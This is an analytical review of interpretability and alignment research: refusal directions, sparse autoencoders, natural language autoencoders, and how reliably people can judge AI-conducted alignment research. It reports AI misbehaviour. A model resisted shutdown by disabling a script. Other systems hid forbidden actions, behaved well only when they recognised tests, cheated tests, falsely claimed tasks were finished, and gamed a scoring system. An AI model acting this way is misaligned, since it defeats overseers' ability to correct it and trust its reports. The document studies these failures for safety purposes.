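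The quality of the board representation also varied with the training data. Li and colleagues trained another version of the model on about 112,000 championship games between people. It chose illegal moves 5.17% of the time, and the best nonlinear probe misclassified 9.4% of squares. The difference could come from the smaller number of games or from the players' strategic choices. Either way, the result from 20 million random games doesn't show that a language model trained on ordinary text represents the world as accurately.

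### One direction for refusal, or several?

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi et al., 2024) reported that a single direction in a chat model's activations controls whether the model refuses harmful requests. Suppressing the direction made models refuse far fewer of 100 harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. The paper called the direction necessary and sufficient for refusal.

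These experiments are good evidence that the direction affects refusal, but they can't show that it is the only one that does. If refusal required two directions, removing either one would stop it.

Two studies from 2025 found a more complicated picture, according to a summary in *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages. Wollschläger and colleagues identified whole families of directions that can control refusal. The families form cones. If r₁ and r₂ are two directions at the edges of a cone, then

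r = a·r₁ + b·r₂

also lies in the cone for any positive a and b, so there are infinitely many such directions. Zhao and colleagues separated refusal from the model's representation of harm. When a jailbreak prevents a refusal, the model may still represent the request as harmful.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 categories of refusal, including refusals because a request is unsafe, because it is too vague, or because the model lacks an ability. Each category had a distinct direction, and related categories had more similar directions. Yet steering with any of these directions had much the same effect: models refused more often, both when they should refuse and when they should answer.

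Different directions don't necessarily mean different mechanisms. Researchers calculate each direction from a different set of requests, so some of the variation may reflect the subject matter. The paper uses sparse autoencoders to argue that the categories share a common core but also have distinct parts. This structure would explain the steering results, but the claim needs the same checks as other findings based on single latents.

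The original claim holds in a narrower form. One direction can strongly affect refusal, but so can several others, and whether a model refuses a request is separate from whether it represents the request as harmful.

### Why these findings lasted

All three teams intervened in their models and got the effects they had predicted. That alone can't explain why the findings lasted. Meng and colleagues' edits to facts also worked as intended, but editing other layers turned out to work about as well. A successful intervention is better evidence when few wrong explanations would predict the same result. An edit to Othello-GPT had to produce the right legal moves for a new board, sometimes one that can't occur in a real game. The refusal experiments only had to change whether a model refused, which many different directions could do, so it is not surprising that later studies found more of them.

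Other teams could also look for the same results in other models. Induction heads are defined by behaviour that anyone can test with random tokens, and Li and colleagues released their Othello model. But repeating a result is useful only if the test could fail. Sparse autoencoders got good interpretability scores on many models, but also on networks with random weights.

Olsson and colleagues rated their evidence separately for small and large models, and for whether induction heads explained some or most of in-context learning. Later research mostly contradicted the claims for which they had rated their evidence as weaker. A reader who remembered only the headline hypothesis could reasonably call it a failure, but the ratings make the later results less surprising.

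### How often do acclaimed results hold up?

These three examples are here because they fared well, so they can't show what share of all acclaimed results hold up. We would learn very little even from a random sample of three. If only 37% of acclaimed results held up, all three in the sample would still hold up about 5% of the time (0.37³ ≈ 0.05).

There seems to be no systematic count of how many published interpretability findings replicate. Two recent projects come close, but both set out to evaluate AI systems as researchers. *Mechanist* (2026) gave AI systems only the main claim from each of 16 recent interpretability papers and graded how well the systems designed and ran their own experiments.

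*The Story is Not the Science* (2026) reran interpretability studies that AI agents had carried out, some of which were themselves replications of human work. In one, the agent reported a correlation of 0.66, but all three reruns gave about 0.72. In another, the agent concluded that its evidence "strongly supports" an explanation even though the circuit it had found scored −4.2%. These are errors by the agents and don't show that the original findings were wrong.

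A proper count of the results that held up would start with a random sample of claims and fix the wording of each one before anyone tested it. Otherwise the Othello paper could count as a success, because the board representation exists, or as a failure, because that representation turned out to be linear. The replications would also have to be reliable, because when an AI system fails to reproduce a result from a one-sentence claim, the claim may be false or the system may have run a poor experiment.

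## What exposed the errors, who found them and how long it took

The decisive test usually came within about a year of the original claim, mostly from a different team in the same field. The delays below run from when the claim was first published to when the test was. Choosing one test as decisive takes some judgement, because doubts often came earlier. For instance, Fabien Roger criticised contrast-consistent search (CCS) nine months before Google DeepMind published its proof.

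| Claim | Decisive test | Delay | Who ran it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided Backpropagation maps explain a classifier's decisions, 2014 | Random weights, 2018 | 4 years | Others in the field | Narrowed |
| Top examples reveal a neuron's role, common practice | Other datasets and random directions, 2021 | No clear start | Others in the field | Narrowed |
| Most neurons are unreadable, 2020 | New reading of old circuits, retraining, 2026 | 6½ years | One of the authors | Disputed |
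| Causal tracing shows where to edit a fact, 2022 | Edits in other layers, 2023 | 11 months | Others in the field | Overturned |
| Edited models know their new facts, 2022 | Letting the models write freely, 2025 | 3 years | Others in the field | Narrowed |
| Induction heads explain most in-context learning, 2022 | Removing different kinds of head, 2025 | 3 years | Others in the field | Narrowed |
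| Redwood's training made its filter much more reliable, 2022 | Short follow-up experiments, 2022 | 4 months | The authors | Narrowed |
| Othello-GPT represents the board nonlinearly, 2022 | Relabelling discs "mine" and "yours", 2023 | 5 months | Others, later joined by an author | Board durable, nonlinearity overturned |
| Logical consistency finds what a model knows, 2022 | Proof and planted distractions, 2023 | 1 year | Others in the field | Overturned |
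| A model forgot Harry Potter, 2023 | Trivia quiz and probes, 2024 | 4 months | Others in the field | Overturned |
| Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) will list a model's concepts, 2023 | Practical classification tasks, 2025 | 1½ years | Teams that used SAEs | Narrowed |
| High interpretability scores show that SAEs found what a model learned, 2023 | Random weights, 2025 | 1¼ years | Others in the field | Overturned |
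| RMU removes dangerous knowledge, 2024 | Retraining on unrelated facts, 2024 | 7 months | Others in the field | Overturned |
| One direction controls refusal, 2024 | Search for other directions, 2025 | 8 months | Others in the field | Narrowed |

The median delay is about a year, but errors probably last longer on average, because the table leaves out errors nobody has found yet. The quickest outside correction concerned a model that Microsoft had released, so anyone could query it. The slowest concerned an assumption that much of the field shared, and few people had a reason to test it.

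### What each kind of test can catch

Null models are useful for testing methods that return an answer whatever they are given. A saliency method will colour the pixels for any network, and an SAE will produce latents for any activations. Randomising a classifier's weights and redrawing its maps takes minutes, while training an SAE on a random network takes about as much compute as training the original SAE. Researchers can run either test before publication. Bricken and colleagues did run a null model in 2023, but their one-layer network was too small to reveal the problem. Null models also can't catch a real effect that researchers have misread, such as when CCS probes learned Alice's opinion, which was present in the activations.

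Simple baselines are usually the quickest check. A linear probe takes seconds to fit, and the CCS paper already contained the comparison with principal component analysis that later undermined its explanation. Baselines can show that a method is unnecessary, but not whether a method that beats them has been understood correctly. They also have to be strong. SAE probes looked competitive until Kantamneni and colleagues let the ordinary probe use the whole text, as the SAE probes did.

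A weak baseline can also hide inside a score. Developers often reported how much of a model's performance survives when an SAE's reconstruction replaces the original activations:

loss recovered = (L₀ − Lₛ) / (L₀ − L)

L is the model's normal loss, Lₛ is its loss with the reconstruction, and L₀ is its loss with the activations set to zero. If these are 2.0, 2.2 and 12, the SAE recovers 9.8/10, or 98%. The score is this high because zeroing the activations damages the model so badly that almost any reconstruction does much better. The missing 2% is a loss increase of 0.2. If ten times as much training computation would lower the loss by only 0.1 at this level, that increase is equivalent to training the model with a hundredth of the computation.

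In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, Bushnaq (2024) estimated that inserting one of the best sparse autoencoders (SAEs) usually reduced a model to the level of one trained with less than a tenth or a hundredth of the computation. Leo Gao, who had worked on OpenAI's SAEs, basically agreed and called the usual scores misleadingly high. So people who knew SAEs well were discussing this weakness before the practical tests of 2025.

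Testing on new data exposes explanations that fit only the texts they came from. This usually takes little more than another run, unless people have to judge the results. Anyone who had labeled BERT's neurons using Quora questions could have checked the labels on Wikipedia text. The hard part is knowing which new data to try. Azaria and Mitchell's truth classifier worked on a new topic but failed on statements containing the word "not".

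Testing a method on downstream tasks is the best way to find out whether it is useful, but a failure may be hard to explain, as Google DeepMind found with its sparse autoencoders (SAEs). The test needed only a few thousand prompts and some probes. Most of the effort went into building the SAEs, so an early version of the test could have saved a lot of work.

The proof about CCS took a few lines of algebra and no computing, so anyone who had written down the loss could have found it before CCS was published. The proof applies to every model, but Google DeepMind still needed the experiments with bananas and Alice to find out which solution training would reach.

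Retraining can mean training an altered model further to see whether lost knowledge returns, or repeating the whole training with a different starting point or design. Further training exposed knowledge that unlearning had hidden, though a failure to recover knowledge is only weak evidence that it is gone. Repeated training exposed SAE latents that depended on the random seed. The amount of training ranges from a short run on a few hundred facts to the 96 SAEs that Gerasimov and colleagues trained.

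Researchers could have run nearly all of these tests before publishing. They often skipped them because the result already looked convincing and nobody on the team had a strong reason to look for flaws, and rarely because they lacked money.

### Authors and outsiders

Authors know things about their own work that nobody else can check. Only Redwood could have discovered that it had trained its story-writing model mostly on the start of an alphabetical archive. Authors can also say plainly that an announcement gave the wrong impression, which ends an argument faster than a critic's paper does. When Google DeepMind explained why it had changed direction, a longtime sceptic of interpretability thanked Nanda in the comments and added that "most people pivot quietly". The commenter thought the outcome was entirely foreseeable and wanted the field to ask why one approach had dominated for years.

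Researchers who correct their own work may have a stake in the result, though. Redwood wrote its original announcement while competing for staff, and corrected it after complaints from outside. Cammarata's revision of his earlier work supports the research programme of the company that now employs him. He may still be right, but an author who changes their mind deserves the same scrutiny as anyone else.

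Outsiders have less reason to protect a result, but they need access to what they are testing. Anthropic kept its SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet private, so most later tests used smaller open models, and defenders can reply that the larger model might be different. Outsiders also make mistakes that proponents are well placed to spot. Two inventors of integrated gradients showed that the first randomisation test had ignored the signs of the pixel scores, and their criticism improved the published version.

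Few of the critics were strictly outsiders, though the philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann come close. A small group did much of the other work. Roger helped test both CCS and unlearning, and Nanda co-wrote papers on activation patching, Othello-GPT, deception detectors and SAEs. The errors would have taken longer to correct if a few people had chosen other projects. People this close to a field are also likely to share its assumptions, which may be partly why the belief about unreadable neurons lasted so long.

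The most convincing negative evidence about SAEs came from people who had wanted them to work and knew how to give them a fair chance. Skill and a willingness to accept disappointing results are together probably worth more than independence alone.

### Two teams change direction

On 1 December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. It now starts with a "North Star", a problem that matters for the safety of very capable AI, and looks for a proxy task that researchers can test on current models.

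The team's reasons were that AI had improved enough for researchers to study worrying behaviour directly, and that near-complete reverse-engineering still seemed far out of reach. Google DeepMind also says that in the six months after *Towards Monosemanticity*, it learned little from its work on SAEs about whether they could make any activation interpretable. It had been improving reconstruction at a given sparsity without knowing how much error would be acceptable. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, was blunter about the value of aiming for near-complete understanding. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda, reports that Nanda considers the most ambitious version of the field probably dead.

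In the team's main example, from Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown no misbehaviour on the company's existing alignment tests because it recognised them as tests. Researchers computed the difference between its activations on prompts describing a test and on prompts describing real use, then subtracted that difference from its activations while it worked. The rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this subtraction. The original 0% was clearly misleading, but the 8% is only an estimate of how the model would behave unobserved, since the subtraction may have changed more than its suspicion of being tested.

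Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. Researchers read the model's written reasoning and suspected that conflicting instructions had confused it. Once they stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, Gemini always complied. They needed no access to the model's activations. They recommend trying such low-effort methods first, and checking after about two weeks whether an open-ended project has produced anything testable.

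Critics doubt that proxy tasks will stop researchers from fooling themselves. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that interpretability researchers do the extra work of looking inside a model, then compete with methods that skip it. The work that survives is the work that beat the baseline, which may not have produced understanding. A commenter on Google DeepMind's post objected that important discoveries often come from curiosity, and that Newton could hardly have explained in advance how mechanics would change the world. The Google DeepMind team partly agrees. Its members disagree about how much undirected research to do, but the team thinks some of the field should do it.

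The post also warns that people can overfit to a proxy task. A lie detector that catches only models that write "I should lie now" would get an excellent score and miss strategic deception. The post suggests that researchers keep trying to break their own proxies, but this relies on the people using a measure to notice when it has stopped working. The record of SAE scores gives little reason to expect that they will.

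Even so, researchers who didn't use a proxy task often relied on a worse proxy, such as reconstruction error, which never had a clear connection to safety. A classification task could at least give Google DeepMind an unwelcome result. Proxy tasks can also measure understanding, as the auditing exercise by Marks's team did.

Anthropic described a similar move a year later, on 3 December 2026, but for different reasons. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had mainly tried to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts. Over the previous year, it had shifted towards work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards new ways of describing what models are doing.

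Lindsey's reasons include a growing need to catch and explain misbehaviour in current models. AI systems, including Claude, had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators wanted to know what the models were "thinking" at the time. Reading a model's written reasoning was also becoming less reliable. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI had reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

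Google DeepMind said that its earlier approach had disappointed it. Anthropic didn't say in its update that the older programme had failed. It gave reasons to want interpretability sooner, and this change in priorities isn't evidence about SAEs.

### Testing natural language autoencoders

A method that Anthropic introduced in May 2026 might help with the monitoring problem Lindsey describes. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train one copy of a language model, the verbalizer, to describe an activation in English. Another copy, the reconstructor, reads only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. If h is the activation, z the description and r(z) the rebuilt activation, training minimises the average of

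L = ‖h − r(z)‖²

The score is explained variance, which is also used to evaluate sparse autoencoders. It starts at about 0.3 to 0.4 and reaches 0.6 to 0.8 in the Claude models tested.

This loss doesn't require a description to be true or even readable. The descriptions are readable because both copies first learn from summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, which the researchers had asked to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each text. A later penalty keeps the verbalizer close to that style. One would therefore expect this training to produce descriptions that sound like thoughts, whether or not they are accurate.

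Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that reconstruction shows only that a description contains enough information to pick out the activation. They also object to how Anthropic presented the method. Anthropic's paper discusses errors at length, but its announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders*, described the method as a way to understand what Claude "thinks but doesn't say", and news outlets soon reported that the method revealed models' real thoughts.

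The paper includes many of the checks that earlier work lacked, perhaps because three of its authors, Kantamneni, Marks and Ziegler, had all seen promising results weaken. The researchers tested whether the two copies were using a private code by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so the reconstructor was mostly using the ordinary meaning of the words.

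They also steered the model by editing descriptions. Claude Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet whose second line would end in "rabbit". The researchers replaced the rabbit in the description with a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference to the model's activations. Claude then rhymed with "mouse" or "house" about half the time. This is decent evidence that the activation influences the rhyme, though Makelov and colleagues' work is a reason not to infer too much from a successful intervention.

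A case involving Russian is more persuasive because it led to a specific prediction about the training data that proved correct. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in other languages, and its descriptions kept referring to the user as a Russian speaker, or a speaker of whichever language the model then answered in. From this, the team guessed that some training examples paired translated prompts with untranslated answers, and later found such examples.

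In a downstream test of natural language autoencoders (NLAs), AI agents investigated a model that Anthropic had trained to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its answers. Agents with an NLA found this root cause more often than agents without one, even when they couldn't search the training data. Sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help. But the researchers had trained the NLA at a layer where earlier work had located the relevant concept, and an NLA from a later layer didn't mention it. Someone auditing an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose. When agents could search only the pretraining documents, they did well without the NLA.

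The claim that NLAs detect when a model suspects a test is harder to check. The researchers looked at 50 tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript if any description mentioned such a suspicion. They counted 4% of ordinary coding sessions, and more than 5% of transcripts in 10 of 16 evaluations. In seven of those ten, Claude never voiced suspicion. The percentage fell or stayed level when the researchers made the prompts more realistic, and rose when they steered Claude towards thinking it was being tested. Šekrst and Geld reply that an activation representing artificial-looking prompts would behave the same way, even if Claude had no belief about being tested.

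The descriptions also often contain false details, such as invented quotations and sources that the text didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise reading them for themes, especially ones that recur over several tokens. They found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Chen (2026) found that unsupported details increased with training in three families of open models, and proposed a different training signal that limits the increase.

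Anthropic released its code and several NLAs for open models, so outsiders could start testing quickly. The most searching test came after five months, when Denamganaï (2026) proved in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* that no reconstruction score can guarantee that a reader will learn the truth. The proof resembles the one about CCS. Suppose the verbalizer swaps "rewarded" and "punished" in every description, and the reconstructor swaps them back before rebuilding the activation. The score stays the same, but a person reading the description is badly misled.

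Denamganaï then measured what readers of the descriptions do learn. A language model acting as a monitor ranked one true account of a conversation against several false ones that differed in a claim or two. As in Garg's test of truth probes, the gain is the monitor's improvement over a floor, divided by the distance from that floor to a perfect score. The floor is the monitor's score when the evidence is shuffled between conversations, which removes any credit for accounts that just sound more plausible. If the floor were 0.50, a score of 0.56 would be a gain of 12%.

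| What the monitor read | Gain |
|---|---|
| NLA descriptions, Qwen2.5-7B | 12% |
| NLA descriptions, Gemma 3 12B | About 25% |
| The conversation itself | 92–100% |

Monitors could use the descriptions to tell which conversation an activation came from, with gains of 58% to 74% for Qwen, but they couldn't tell much about which detailed account of the conversation was true. Anthropic could fairly reply that it had already told people not to trust the details, and anyone with the conversation can check them.

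Another of Denamganaï's experiments is more worrying, because the answer couldn't be found in the conversation. Some multiple-choice prompts contained a hint, and each was run again without it to see whether the hint had changed the model's answer. A linear probe could detect from the activations whether it had. The NLA descriptions never mentioned the hint, and monitors reading them recovered little about its effect. Hidden influence of this kind is what people would most like to detect with an NLA. The two models tested are small, and Claude's NLAs might do better, but outsiders can't test those.

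The results are more favourable on new data. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied NLAs to the difference between a model's activations before and after further training. Some of the models had learned to conceal a secret word, and the NLAs' descriptions revealed the word in most cases.

Baselines have received less attention. Anthropic's researchers acknowledge that their evaluations during training used facts a language model could probably have worked out from the text. When they adapted NLAs to answer questions about activations, a simpler method that needs less compute was often competitive. That method trains a model to reproduce the text just before an activation. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) makes a better comparison by asking the original model directly, in 32 wordings, for facts such as a writer's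 native language. This checks whether a description reveals something the model wouldn't otherwise say.

The auditing experiment still seems to need a placebo, in which agents receive descriptions written in the same style by a language model that saw only the text, not the activations. If those agents did as well as agents given the real descriptions, the benefit would come from having a second model comment on the text.

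The other is a null model with random weights. Researchers would keep the trained verbalizer and reconstructor but give them activations from a network that had learned nothing. In a similar study that Denamganaï cites, an NLA was started on implausible descriptions, and reconstruction ended up nearly as good as usual although about a tenth as many of its claims were judged plausible. A random network would instead test how much of a convincing description comes from the input text and how much from anything the model has learned to do with it. Reinforcement learning for an NLA on Google's Gemma 3 27B took a day and a half on 16 processors, or about 576 processor-hours, so an AI company could easily afford the test.

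## What the record implies for judging research done by AI

AI agents already do some alignment research, and developers hope to hand over much more of it. People would then have to judge the agents' work, in a field where they have often misjudged their own. The history of overturned results supports two opposite predictions about how well they would do this.

### The argument for pessimism

Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, take their examples of human error from physics and psychology. Most physicists in the 19th century, for instance, believed that light travels through an invisible medium called the aether. Errors in alignment research are closer evidence. Combined with the paper's account of AI research, they give this argument:

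1. Experts accepted wrong results about AI systems, often for a year or more, although nobody had optimised those results to hide their errors.
2. Developers train AI systems partly on human approval, so the errors left in AI research will tend to be the ones people miss.
3. AI systems also make mistakes that reviewers don't look for, because people rarely make them.
4. Copies of one system share its flaws, so they will tend to repeat a mistake and overlook it in each other's work.
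5. More false results will therefore get past reviewers than do now.

Human researchers also want approval, as Redwood's first announcement of its injury filter showed, and they generally publish the results that look best. But this pressure is mild compared with that of training, which repeatedly adjusts a system towards whatever its judges prefer.

Some evidence suggests that current AI systems try to make their work look good. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026) says that they often oversell their work and fail to mention problems, mostly on larger and harder tasks. Bowkis and colleagues cite the developers' own figures for coding tasks that were impossible to complete, on which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished in 29% of samples. This behavior is fairly easy to catch, though, so it doesn't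 show that AI systems can already deceive a careful expert.

Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent making an unfamiliar mistake. It writes a test for scheming (the covert pursuit of a hidden aim) and saves it in a file called "scheming_test.py". The model being tested might see the name and behave well. Anyone who noticed the name could fix it in seconds, but a reviewer used to human colleagues might never check.

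Bowkis and colleagues worry most about what they call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks. Fuzzy tasks have no clear criterion for success, and they are hard to supervise when people's judgement of the answers is systematically wrong. Asking more people won't help much, because they will tend to make the same mistake. Many fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise. For example, nobody can write an exact rule for recognising a bus in a photograph, but people reliably agree on whether one is there. Deciding what an honesty test reveals about a system much more capable than the ones people have studied is probably a hard-to-supervise fuzzy task.

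Tasks that depend on judgement can later become checkable without it. In early 2023, people had to use judgement to decide what contrast-consistent search (CCS) had found, and many were too optimistic. By the end of that year, there was a proof that was hard to think of but that anyone could check.

### Ten papers with one shared assumption

People can make mistakes when they combine the results of several papers, even if each paper is sound. In the plan that Bowkis and colleagues examine, AI agents and people study the next, more capable system and estimate the probability that it isn't scheming. If the estimate is high enough, the developer deploys that system, which then helps to assess its successor.

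Suppose the agents write ten papers, each with some evidence that the next system is not scheming. Together the papers look convincing, but they may all assume the persona selection model, roughly the theory that an AI system behaves like a character its training selected. If that theory is wrong, all ten papers could fail at once.

Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Start with even odds that the system is scheming. Each paper reports a test that an honest system always passes and a scheming one passes half the time. If the tests are independent, a scheming system passes all ten with probability (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024, and the probability of scheming after ten passes is

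(1/1,024) / (1 + 1/1,024) ≈ 0.1%

Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, in which case a scheming system would pass every test. The probability that it passes all ten is then 0.9/1,024 + 0.1 ≈ 0.101, and the probability of scheming becomes

0.101 / (1 + 0.101) ≈ 9.2%

That is more than 90 times as high. Writing 90 more papers on the same assumption would only lower it to 9.1%. Checking the assumption would be far more useful, but someone has to notice that the papers share it.

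Human research has this problem too. The belief that most neurons are unreadable shaped years of work on sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Commenters on a summary of the paper compared the problem to mortgage investing before 2008. Analysts estimated risks from a period when house prices had only risen, so their models all failed when prices fell.

Bowkis and colleagues consider having an agent pick out a few key papers, which would leave fewer connections to track. People would then have to trust the agent's choice, which is also hard to check.

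### The argument for optimism

The same history can be read more hopefully, because researchers found these errors, often with little effort. A developer could require agents to run the tests that people skipped.

An agent could try every new interpretability method on a random network, compare it with the best simple baseline, and repeat the experiments with different seeds and several kinds of text before anyone read the paper. If these tests catch most errors, AI research could end up more reliable than human research, and corrections that used to take a year might take a day.

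This is a good argument for running the known tests routinely, but it works less well for errors that need a new test. Randomising a network takes little compute, but for years nobody thought of using it to test saliency maps. Farquhar's team had to think of adding Alice's opinion to the prompts before they could show that CCS would follow it. An agent that knows which tests its paper must pass may also find ways to pass them when its claims are wrong, and a checking agent built on the same model may miss the same errors as the agent that wrote the paper.

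How quickly errors are found also matters. Most errors in alignment research so far have wasted effort without causing much harm, so a year's delay in finding them was tolerable. Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, points out that a developer can try again when a mistake ruins a training run. The developer might not get a second attempt after a mistake in the argument that a powerful system is safe to use.

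### Would people simply trust AI research less?

One commenter on the summary thought that Bowkis and colleagues worry too much about false confidence. The commenter argued that people usually consider how much they trust a source, so they will give AI research less weight if they know it contains many errors but can't tell where. The commenter imagined millions of AI papers that look as good as human ones but change people's minds only as much as thousands of human papers would. The main problem would then be weak evidence and slow progress, and people's beliefs would change little.

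An invented example shows what this discounting requires. Agents produce 100 results, 30 of which are sound. Reviewers accept all the sound ones and catch a share c of the other 70, so

share of accepted results that are sound = 30 / (30 + 70 × (1 − c))

| Unsound results caught | Unsound results accepted | All results accepted | Share of accepted results that are sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 14 | 44 | 68% |
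| 40% | 42 | 72 | 42% |

Readers who know that only 42% of accepted results are sound can discount them accordingly, but those who think the figure is 68% will be overconfident. They can't easily find out which figure is right, because they can't tell from the number of accepted results how many errors the reviewers missed. Worse reviewing also makes the agents look more productive, since 72 results are accepted instead of 44. For 90% of accepted results to be sound, reviewers would have to catch more than 95% of unsound results.

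Discounting also works best when errors point in different directions. If most of the 42 unsound results wrongly suggest that a system is safe, a reader who gives each one a little less weight may still combine them and become confident in the wrong conclusion.

The commenter is probably right that many people would be sceptical of AI research, but weak evidence is only harmless if people wait for better evidence before they act. A company that already thinks its next system is safe, and is racing a competitor, could deploy it even if no AI-written paper had changed its mind.

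### Starting with research that people can check

Carlsmith is more hopeful about automating alignment research, if people start with the parts they can check. He sorts research by how people judge it. In "number go up" work, they check whether a score improved. In normal science, they ask whether an experiment was well designed and what its results mean, and they can run more experiments to find out. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or long-range forecasting, they have to rely mostly on thinking and arguing.

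People have a poor record of agreeing on conceptual questions and a much better one in normal science. Carlsmith counts a lot of alignment research as normal science. It has advantages over biology, because researchers can see and change every number inside a model, and experiments run at the speed of computers. Carlsmith would therefore automate this work first, then use it to improve the methods for judging the rest of alignment research. For example, AI agents could run large numbers of experiments on whether debates between AI systems help people reach the right answer.

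However, most of the overturned results came from the kind of research that Carlsmith expects people to judge well. Work on probes, fact editing and SAEs involved plenty of experiments. The numbers were usually correct, but people misread what they meant.

A commenter on the essay made a similar point with an example from biology. Published figures for how long the brain takes to reabsorb a signalling chemical differ about tenfold, and both measurements are repeatable. The commenter's explanation is that one of them rests on a wrong assumption about what it measures, which repeating the measurement would not reveal. Carlsmith replied that thinking of such an explanation takes conceptual skill, but that experiments can test it once somebody has proposed it.

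The alignment cases fit that reply fairly well, since experiments settled many of them after someone proposed another explanation. The commenter's next objection is harder to answer. A person can check an AI reviewer's claim that a paper has overlooked something, but has no comparable way to check a claim that the paper has overlooked nothing.

Carlsmith also accepts that the final argument for a system's safety is partly conceptual, because somebody has to combine many kinds of evidence into one judgement. Bowkis and colleagues worry most about this step, so the two sides disagree more about how much checkable research could reduce the danger than about the danger itself.

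### Nine agents and a score

Anthropic has published two large trials of automated alignment research, both on problems with a clear score. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) describes the first, which studied how to train a strong model using only labels from a weaker one. This stands in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. The weak model gets some labels wrong, and the strong model should learn the task without copying the mistakes.

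The score is the share of the performance gap that a method recovers:

performance gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

The ceiling is the strong model's accuracy when it trains on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling is 80%, the method recovers 15 of the 20 percentage points between the teacher and the ceiling, or 0.75 of the gap.

The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a score of 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days. Anthropic estimates that the agents worked a combined 800 hours and cost about $18,000. The agents had more time than the two people and could invent new methods, so the comparison is uneven, but the improvement is large for the money.

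The agents also found several ways to raise scores without solving the problem:

- On maths questions, they noticed that the most common answer was often the right one.
- On programming questions, they worked out which programs came from the same AI model and which models tended to be right. They also ran the programs to see whether they worked, which made the weak teacher unnecessary.
- They trained a model with many random seeds, kept the luckiest version and used it to train the next one.
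- They extracted answers from the scoring system. An agent changed its answer to one test question, left the rest alone and checked whether the score went up.

None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and when they blocked some, the agents found others. Wen and colleagues don't explain how they noticed the tricks. Limiting submissions stopped the cheating only when the limit was about ten in hundreds of hours of work.

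The researchers had included an out-of-distribution test, the kind that had exposed faults in several truth probes, but it missed the shortcuts in the maths and programming data because they worked on the new questions too. Wen and colleagues recommend testing the agents' ideas on entirely different datasets, and did so with two ideas from the chat task. The best one also worked on maths and programming, while the other worked on maths but failed on programming. These results are better evidence than the 0.97, because the agents had received scores on the chat test throughout.

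Wen and colleagues tried one of the leading ideas on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system, and it gained half a point, which was within the noise. They suspect that they hadn't drawn out the model's own judgements well enough. They also say that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular data and models the agents worked with.

One of the highest-scoring ideas, at 0.93, reuses CCS. It trains a CCS probe on the strong model and gives more weight to examples where the probe and the weak teacher agree. In the description, the probe finds a "truth direction", although the proof and experiments of 2023 had shown that the CCS loss doesn't identify truth. The method may still be useful, because the researchers had correct labels and could measure whether it helped, but the high score doesn't show that the explanation is right. Someone who used the method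 on questions without known answers could get a model that had learned a popular misconception, and would have no correct labels to detect it with.

### Ten alignment failures

The second trial, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), gave agents ten kinds of bad behaviour to reduce in small open models. The behaviours included deception, flattery and helping with harmful requests, and five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each. The agents read earlier research, proposed a training method, tried it for about 30 minutes on one processor and shared the result.

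Each behaviour had three to five tests. For each one, the researchers calculated how much of the distance to a perfect score a method had covered, then took the geometric mean. With three tests, this is the cube root of the product:

overall score = (c₁ × c₂ × c₃)^(1/3)

A method that covers 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1 of the distance on three tests scores 0.4, while the ordinary average would be 0.57. If it makes no improvement on one of the tests, it scores zero. This makes it harder to succeed by exploiting a single test. In a separate experiment, agents that optimised only one test didn't find a method that generalised.

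Anthropic reports that the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap. For all ten behaviours, the top method also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen. Some of these tests were more different from the earlier ones than others. For prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in its data, the new test involved using tools. For power-seeking, it used new games from a collection the agents had already optimised against. The chosen methods also helped larger models. When another AI system, Claude Sonnet 4.6, invented new scenarios and judged the conversations, the methods reduced the bad behaviour in almost every comparison.

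The agents' best methods outscored ideas from 28 human researchers on all seven behaviours for which people had submitted any. The people had up to eight hours each and could not revise their ideas after seeing a score, so Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. They also point out that picking the best of about 150 methods biases the agents' score upwards. If all 150 were equally good and each score had a random error with a standard deviation of 2 points, the highest would be about 5 points too high on average.

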